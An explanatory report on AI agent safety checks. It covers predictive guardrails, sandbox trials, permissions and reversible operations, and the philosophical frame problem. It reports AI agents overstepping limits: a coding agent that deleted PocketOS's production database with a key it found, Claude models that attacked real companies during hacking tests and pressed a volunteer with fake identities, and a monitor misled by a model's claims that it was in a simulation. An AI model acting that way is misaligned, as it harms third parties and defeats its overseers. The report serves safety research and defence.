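Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with several other checks, including SafePred, on four sets of recorded runs:

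| Test set | DreamGuard, unsafe runs flagged | DreamGuard, safe runs flagged | SafePred, unsafe runs flagged | SafePred, safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, which also supplied its training data. On AgentDojo, it flagged almost three in ten safe runs. In this table, a flag at any point in an unsafe run counts as a detection, even after the damage. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, but in only 34.8% on ASSE-Security. In a live test with an agent running on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness.

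SafePred's figures here are not directly comparable with the 99.0% and 97.6% compliance rates that Chen and colleagues reported. Those rates include tasks that the agent would have done safely without the check, which made up 87% of tasks on OS-Harm. Lin and colleagues counted only unsafe runs, and the runs were recorded, so the agent could not respond to feedback. The tasks and policies also differed. Still, a check that flags between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs is much weaker than the earlier compliance rates suggest.

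DreamGuard learned what counts as a hazard from labelled steps and has no written list of harms. An office that wanted to protect its payroll script would probably need labelled examples of damage to such programs, whereas a SafePred user could add a sentence to the policies. DreamGuard also cannot suggest a safer action.

### Do the predictions make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined each stage between a prediction and the agent's next action. They gave agents predictions in three ways:

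- With no prediction, the agent acted on its own reasoning.
- With advisory predictions, the agent could consult a predictor modelled on SafePred and was free to ignore it.
- With enforced predictions, the check examined every eligible action and blocked those it judged too risky. The agent then had to propose something else, which went through the same check.

The experiments used two environments. HarnessAudit contains office workflows with limits on which tools, files and information each agent may use. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. Four models acted as agents, and each normally served as its own predictor. Seven models took part in separate prediction tests.

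#### Office workflows

The safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent breaks a limit on tools, resources or information. A score of 85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of tasks were safe. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Agent | Adherence: none | Advisory | Enforced | Completion: none | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
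| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Enforced checks raised adherence for all four agents. Qwen3.5-27B's adherence rose by more than eight points with little loss in completion, while GLM-5.3-Flash's adherence rose by ten points but its completion fell by more than eight. Advisory predictions lowered adherence for two of the four agents.

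Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B with two other predictors, and reran it without predictions for each comparison. Its three scores without predictions were 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40. Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.69 points is not much larger than that spread. With the other predictors, enforced checks improved Qwen3.5-27B's adherence by about three to four points, less than half the gain from its own predictions.

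Enforcing the checks also increased the use of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). The average office task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with enforced checks, a 6.3-fold increase. In the household tasks, the increase was 3.2-fold.

#### Household tasks

Enforced checks did not reliably help in the household tasks. The share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. That share fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and by at most 1.5 percentage points for the other two agents.

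Chance may also explain those small falls. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never called the advisory predictor, yet its rate of confirmed safe success was 22.0% with the predictor available and 27.5% without it. The predictions therefore cannot have caused the difference, though the extra tool in the model's instructions may have.

A correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. In one run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although its assessment still mentioned the live strip. The check let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety test.

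In the office workflows, agents with advisory predictions consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of tasks and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe ranged from 0% to 20%. Agents also used favourable predictions as confirmation. In one run, an agent filed a compliance report after the predictor found no risk, and the evaluator later recorded an access violation.

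#### Predicting several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded runs. For each action, a predictor had to judge whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The later action was up to five actions ahead in the office workflows and up to two ahead in the household tasks.

Several models detected a much smaller share of risky cases when assessing actions after the current one. Their overall accuracy could still stay fairly stable because most actions were safe. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a relatively steady detection rate when it judged later actions directly.

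The researchers illustrate the task with an agent that reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and publishes it with people's names left in. Flagging the publication from the first step requires predicting that the agent will leave the names in. Missing the problem at that stage may do no harm, since an enforced check would examine the publication again when the agent proposed it.

The Python upgrade is different because the upgrade itself causes the damage. The services fail afterwards, and the agent takes no later action that the check could stop. Zhao and colleagues labelled agents' later actions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a model predicts this kind of delayed damage.

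The policies also affected the results. In the household tests, predictors most often combined high accuracy with poor detection when they had only general safety guidance, or rules extracted from other tasks, instead of the full rules for the task.

### Corrupted predictions

If agents become safer because they learn what an action will do, scrambling the predictions should remove much of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this with enforced checks in the office workflows. They changed the feedback in five ways: deleting the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text, damaging its key words, replacing it with filler of similar length, and reversing the entire assessment.

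The first four changes left the original decision to block or allow the action in place. Only the reversal changed the decision, so that the check allowed actions the predictor considered risky and blocked those it considered safe. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback | Decision to block or allow | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | 76.81 | 83.63 |
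| Normal prediction | Original | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Unrelated text | Original | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Reversed assessment | Reversed | 90.13 | 13.67 |

With unrelated text, the agent became slightly more compliant and completed less of its work. The reversed check had the highest adherence score of the four, although it was designed to be wrong. It presumably blocked most ordinary actions, leaving the agent few chances to break rules. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the reversed check produced perfect adherence and a completion score of 4.70.

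The results for unrelated text varied between models. GLM-5.3-Flash also scored higher on adherence and lower on completion when explanations were missing, unrelated or damaged. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower on both, so the content of the explanation probably did affect its scores.

A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a check's predictions are good. The first four changes show that the decision to block can provide much of the safety benefit without a meaningful explanation. They do not show that prediction is useless, because the decision still came from a real prediction. An experimenter could measure the value of the prediction itself by comparing the check with one that blocks the same share of actions at random.

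The earlier SafePred results partly withstand this criticism. Its agents completed more tasks and complied more often, so they were not safer merely because they did less. But Chen and colleagues did not compare SafePred with scrambled feedback or random blocking. One of their experiments fits the later findings. When they removed the explanations of risk from the long-term tasks, the agent complied with the policies every time but completed only 15.9% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% with no check at all. The explanations seem mainly to help agents find another way to finish the task.

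### Running the action in a copy

A computer can often run an action on a copy of its files and programs, called a sandbox, but physical robots have no equivalent. For each proposed action, Zhao and colleagues recreated the current state in a separate sandbox, ran the action there and checked the outcome against the safety rules. They ran the action in the live environment only if the check allowed it.

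| Agent | Adherence: predicted | Adherence: trial in a copy | Completion: predicted | Completion: trial in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.10 | 84.71 | 82.41 | 78.30 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.50 | 73.77 | 77.26 | 78.59 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.20 | 82.38 | 88.16 | 89.70 |

The trials helped Gemini-3.7-Flash considerably, but for the other two agents they were no better than predictions. Violations remained in every case. A trial covers one action from one starting point, and the agent may later do something that makes the trial's result irrelevant. The result also depends on the available safety checks. If an agent changes the Python version in a copy and the checks examine only the project, the trial will pass even if the change broke the payroll script in the same copy. To detect this, the engineer would need to run the script or let the copy run until the next payday.

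#### What a copy leaves out

A company can test an agent's action on a copy of its own computer, but the copy doesn't include other people's computers. If the agent emails a customer, the company can copy its own mail program but not the customer's inbox or the customer. With the copy disconnected from the network, the test can't send the email, so the company can't see what would happen after delivery. Leaving the copy connected lets the test affect real systems, which has happened in evaluations of AI agents.

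Engineers can put simulated services in the copy to answer the agent's requests. ToolEmu, which *POLAR* (2026) describes as a pre-deployment guard, emulates tool calls this way. But a simulated customer or payment service is another model that covers only some consequences, so the trial again depends on somebody having included the one that matters.

*Cordon* (2026) separates changes that stay inside an agent's workspace from effects that become visible outside it. Software can restore an edited file or a deleted local folder. Messages, network requests and calls to other services may be irreversible once released, so software has to delay, audit or compensate for them. A trial in a copy of the workspace can therefore be much more informative about a file edit than about an email.

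### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production, or live, database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was working on a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes before customers use them.

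The agent found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single delete request, which took nine seconds and removed the production database and the backups attached to the same volume.

Crane later asked the agent for its reasons. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", without checking whether environments shared the volume's identifier. Language models' explanations of their own behaviour can be inaccurate, so this reply doesn't prove what produced the command. But Railway's documentation makes the mistake easy to understand.

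Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a "volume instance", which is a volume in a specific environment, from a "volume", the larger object to which those instances belong. Some requests, such as changing where the storage appears in the file system, act on an instance, but the delete request acts on the volume "and all its data". An agent that meant to delete only the staging instance could therefore send a request that also affected other environments.

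#### Other assumptions about the same command

People had also misjudged what the command could affect. Crane had created the access key to manage website addresses and did not know that it could delete storage. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the key had access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complained that Railway had no way to restrict keys by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, including keys for a single project or environment, but admitted that the key-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

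Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a delete request sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway already knew this. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

Even the first reports of the damage were partly wrong. Crane believed that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and restored the service from it. Railway also kept disaster backups off site, and Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

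#### Would a prediction have stopped it?

A predictor with a policy against destructive commands might well have blocked the request, since deleting storage is dangerous in any environment. But the agent already had a written rule against destructive commands the user had not requested, and the rule did not stop it. An enforced check would have been stronger than an instruction, because the agent could not have proceeded once the check blocked the request.

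If the policy had allowed deletions in staging, the check would have depended on the predictor correctly predicting that the request would reach production. A predictor that used the same language model as the agent could easily have made the same guess as the agent, as could any model given only the command and the staging screen. A trial in a copy of staging would have deleted the copied volume and shown no damage to customers, because the copy would not have contained production.

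### Limiting what an action can reach

Engineers can also restrict an agent's permissions in advance, so that a wrong prediction does less damage. A key limited to managing website addresses would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, even if the agent and its predictor were wrong about volumes.

#### Permissions

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. In practice, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not its current task needs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five places where engineers can apply the principle. In the PocketOS case, they would have meant the following:

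| Level | What it limits | A possible limit at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent has | No tool for deleting storage |
| Single call | Whether this step needs the tool | No deletion while fixing login details |
| Arguments | Which object, recipient or amount | Only storage that belongs to staging |
| Data returned | What information the agent receives | Hide access keys found in files |
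| Delegation | What a helper agent may do | No more access than its part of the task needs |

The agent made the deletion with a general command that can send almost any request over the internet and a key it had found, rather than with a dedicated deletion tool. Limiting the tool list alone would not have prevented this if the list still allowed that command. Hiding the key would have helped, and so would a limit enforced by Railway, since every request had to pass through Railway's servers.

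*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts rules about tools and their arguments. Any change that would widen the agent's permissions needs approval. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules, which keeps the final check predictable. But the software can examine only what the call contains, and the PocketOS request contained a volume identifier with no mention of production. A rule allowing only staging storage would have required someone to record beforehand which identifiers reached production.

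Narrow permissions also have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Permissions also cannot prevent harm from actions that the task requires. For example, an agent that needs to email customers can still send the intended customer the wrong message.

#### Isolation

Isolation separates programs so that a mistake in one cannot reach another. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also covers IsolateGPT, which runs each untrusted application in its own compartment and routes messages between them through a central hub that checks permissions. In the Python project, a container or virtual machine would have isolated the agent's work in the same way, letting it change the Python version there without affecting the computer's own.

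PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but a key available in staging could delete production data through the hosting company's control system, which managed both. An engineer who tested only whether staging programs could open the production database might have found nothing wrong.

#### Reversible operations

Engineers can also replace an irreversible operation with one that people can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions by what can be done afterwards:

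- A reversible action a has an inverse a⁻¹, and doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no remedy, or none at a reasonable cost.

The same action can move from one class to another when a company changes its systems. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made delete requests from software wait 48 hours, as those from the dashboard already did. It also delayed deletion of the attached backups. Railway's announcement, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), says an "overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data with one request. The new rule does not require predicting whether a deletion will be harmful.

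Undoing several steps is harder. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for every step of a workflow and runs these in reverse order after a failure. But *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that a compensating action can itself fail, for lack of permission or because something else now depends on the earlier step. An error message from another company's server also does not prove that nothing happened there, so an agent that retries a payment after such an error may pay twice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

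*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back changes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard declaration for agents' tools, because existing labels do not directly specify which operation undoes an action, who may restore the data, what restoring it costs or how long it remains possible.

A 48-hour window helps only if somebody notices the mistake in that time. The loss of a live database is obvious within minutes, but a monthly payroll script could stay broken for weeks before anyone noticed.

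Restoring data also doesn't undo every consequence of deleting it. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct records from payments, calendars and emails. The recovered database contained the missing reservations, but the recovery came after those customers had arrived for their cars.

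## Test environments that were open to the real internet

At PocketOS, an agent working in a test environment deleted live data with a key that also worked outside that environment. In 2026, Anthropic found a similar gap in the environments it used to test how well its Claude models could hack.

A predictive simulator calculates what an action would do without running it. If an agent deletes a company's database in a simulator, no real database changes, even if the simulator gets details of the company wrong. A sealed test environment actually runs the agent's commands on computers set aside for testing, so it protects outsiders only if those computers have no connection to them.

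Engineers can improve a simulator by adding whatever it leaves out, but adding a more realistic fake company to a test network does not close an open connection. Cables, routers and access settings determine whether a command can reach a real company. If a router allows a connection out, a command can get through even when the engineers' diagram shows no way out, so engineers need to check by trying to connect.

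### Four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find hidden information, the "flag". Anthropic switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. In the prompts, the models were told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the machines did have a live connection, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the environments. Neither company knew about the connection.

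The July report covers three incidents, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth. Together they involved seven runs:

| Model | Runs | Why it turned to outsiders | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took login details and user data, and deleted a user's account in one run |
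| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It hoped the fictional company would install a malicious package from a public software registry | 15 outside systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target had shut down, so it searched nearby addresses | Broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |
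| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took control of a machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |

The security company had no part in Mythos 5's scenario, and the model had no information about it. The company's scanner routinely installed new packages to check them for malware, and leaked its login details while doing so. The registry removed the package within an hour.

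Obstacles in the exercises contributed to several of the attacks. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against its intended target before it found the real company. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when the target became unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

### Searching the records

Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Those models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models already had an open internet connection, so they did not need to break out of isolation.

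The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six of the seven incidents. Spot checks can easily miss incidents this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The two affected organisations that it reached in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

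The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is fairly good evidence that no similar attack went unnoticed, although Claude would have missed any attack in the roughly 98% of transcripts that the scan did not flag.

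### The wiring and the models' reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended. In their prompts, the models were told that there was no internet and were given no limits on where to look for the flag. Hacking exercises also often include realistic details, so such details were not clear evidence that a target was real.

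In September, Anthropic revised this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It now identified two faults in the models, which were biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic still held that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents. The misconfiguration let the models reach outsiders, but it doesn't explain why they kept going as signs accumulated that the internet was real.

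How much disbelief could a false prompt justify? Suppose that a model starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and that each independent sign it meets is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. (These figures are invented.) Bayes' rule then gives:

| Signs seen | Probability that the internet is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 99% |

The prompt could therefore excuse some doubt about the first sign, but not about dozens of them.

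This reasoning fails if the model treats a perfect replica as a serious possibility, because a perfect replica would produce the same signs as the real internet. The internal research model concluded that it was inside such a replica even after it had matched a security certificate to the genuine one. Other signs did seem to point to a simulation, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But no observation could rule out a perfect replica, so the model needed to estimate how likely it was that somebody had built one for a hacking exercise, and to consider who would be harmed if the internet was real.

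Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. When outside scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

To test for bias, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation and not addressed the question for the rest. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read the false statement about internet access and had to answer a direct question. Still, the prompt alone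 can't easily explain why Mythos 5 called results simulated about 70 times as often as it called them real.

Anthropic also paused copies of the run and questioned the model. At one point, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. A safety check with a 3% limit would have blocked the action on the first answer and allowed it on the second, although the model had received no new evidence.

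### Changing the evidence

In the most informative experiments, Anthropic took a recorded run, edited the evidence the model had seen just before a decision, and let the model continue from there. The longer continuations were predictive simulations in which another Claude model made up the response to each command, so no command could reach the internet.

| Model | Change | Continued without the change | Continued with it |
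|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note to the model prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

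Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model was just as willing to act. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by the route it had planned, but in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

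Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it. It changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not in response to further evidence that the company was real.

Whether the internal research model stopped its attack depended heavily on whether it believed the target was real. It never stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement in its reasoning saying the internet was simulated, and always stopped when the inserted statement said the target was real. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model recognised a real company and ended its attack unprompted. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

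Instructions worked best when the model had just read them. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The internal research model also needed permission to end an impossible task without penalty. With that permission, it ended the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

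All these continuations began partway through a run, so some of the harmful behaviour may have followed from what the model had already done. Other language models graded the results, and Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

#### Why a model might expect a simulation

Many of the environments used to train these models are simulated, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. Mythos 5 used this conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour, such as paying with a colleague's card, in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Anthropic suggests that training in simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it did not find a single root cause.

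Anthropic regrets training the final version of Mythos 5 without some impossible tasks it had built, in which the model earned its reward by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final version averaged 4.1, and a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8.

### Testing the later models

Anthropic then built new exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

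The two newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that harms companies because it has correctly recognised them as fake might spare real ones, or it might mistake real ones for fake and harm them too. The exercise cannot distinguish between these possibilities. An automated auditor also adapted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

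The older Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than both newer models, but it had attacked a real company in four runs. A low score in the simulated exercise is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely on an open network.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found similar behaviour in its own simulated tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its victims as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

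XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. A model that suspects it is in a test might behave well because it expects to be watched, or attack because it expects nobody to be hurt.

### A monitor that relied on the model's account

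Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor is a language model that reads transcripts after a run, including the reasoning the monitored model wrote before each action. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

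Removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's run, but probably only because that model had written about the harm it caused. An evaluator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

The monitors that Anthropic built after the July disclosures block actions before they run, and they reliably caught the behaviour in these transcripts. But the designers already knew what had gone wrong, so this result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident.

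### Tests with intended internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access during its hacking tests, so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But the sandbox was not meant to keep agents off the public internet, so it did not protect anyone there.

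In July 2026, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

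These results weaken the argument that a false statement about internet access caused the behaviour, since the access here was intentional. Setup errors still played a part in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and went outside the rules anyway. AISI had given the agents no instruction against using the internet this way, because it had not thought one necessary for models trained to behave well.

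AISI noticed the problem only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Later safeguards

At the end of August, Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt new practices for models with reduced safeguards, and adopted them itself:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
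- Before the real runs, the model tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that the challenge has a solution.
- The prompt states which systems the model may touch.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

The prompt should also give boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the environment's isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat everything it can reach as simulated.

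AISI made similar changes, adding monitoring during each run and finer control over network connections. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic also had problems with live websites outside hacking exercises. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its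 internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

One drawback of the suspension is that a model may behave differently on a sealed network than on the real internet. In August, Anthropic was still planning to allow internet access for evaluations that needed it, as long as testers could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds.

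In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, was a separate and smaller piece of work. It states that it relied solely on the company's internal risk report from August.

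## Whether any model can be wide enough

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines could reach the internet, so neither had a reason to ask what a model might do to a real company. Similarly, a drone operator who knows nothing about horses has no reason to ask how the drone might affect them. One response is to keep widening the safety model until it includes everything that matters, but then somebody has to work out what matters, which is an old problem in artificial intelligence.

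### The frame problem

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but never works out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, identifies irrelevant implications so that it can ignore them. It is still adding to its list of thousands when its bomb goes off.

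R1's model already included the bomb, so a wider model would not have helped. The robot needed to pick out one consequence among thousands, and its successors ran out of time because they examined other consequences first.

McCarthy and Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for the narrower difficulty of having to state what each action leaves unchanged when describing actions in logic. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, writing a separate sentence for every fact an action leaves unchanged could require almost 50,000 sentences. Dennett uses the term for the broader question of how any agent with limited time finds the consequences that matter. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, similarly defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

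Wheeler also discusses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who blamed the problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world. Even if Dreyfus was right about intelligence in general, a predictive safety check still has to represent the world.

Language models have made R1's mistake much less likely. A current model asked about the plan would almost certainly mention the bomb without first considering the walls. But facts specific to one place are still easy to miss, such as the payroll script needing an old version of Python.

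### Small worlds

Decision theorists have studied the related question of when a person can safely decide using a simplified picture. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of rational choice in which a person lists the possible states of the world and the result of each action in each state, then picks the action with the best average result. Savage called a simplified list a small world, as opposed to the grand world, which leaves nothing out. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

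A manufacturer comparing how much tin different cans use faces a small-world problem. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts this problem with designing an aircraft's flight control system, whose operating conditions are too complex and uncertain for anyone to list.

A simplified model gives the same answer as a fuller one under a condition that is easy to write down. Let c be an outcome in the small model, such as "delivered without a collision", and let y be the detail it omits. The small model's harm score h(c) is correct for action a if

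h(c) = Σ P(y | c, a) · H(c, y)

where H(c, y) is the harm in the fuller model and the sum runs over the possible details. The score has to equal the average harm hidden inside the outcome. If that average differs between two actions, no single score can be correct for both.

Suppose a drone can fly over the paddock or around it. These invented figures give the harms per 10,000 flights and count a rider's fall as equal to a collision:

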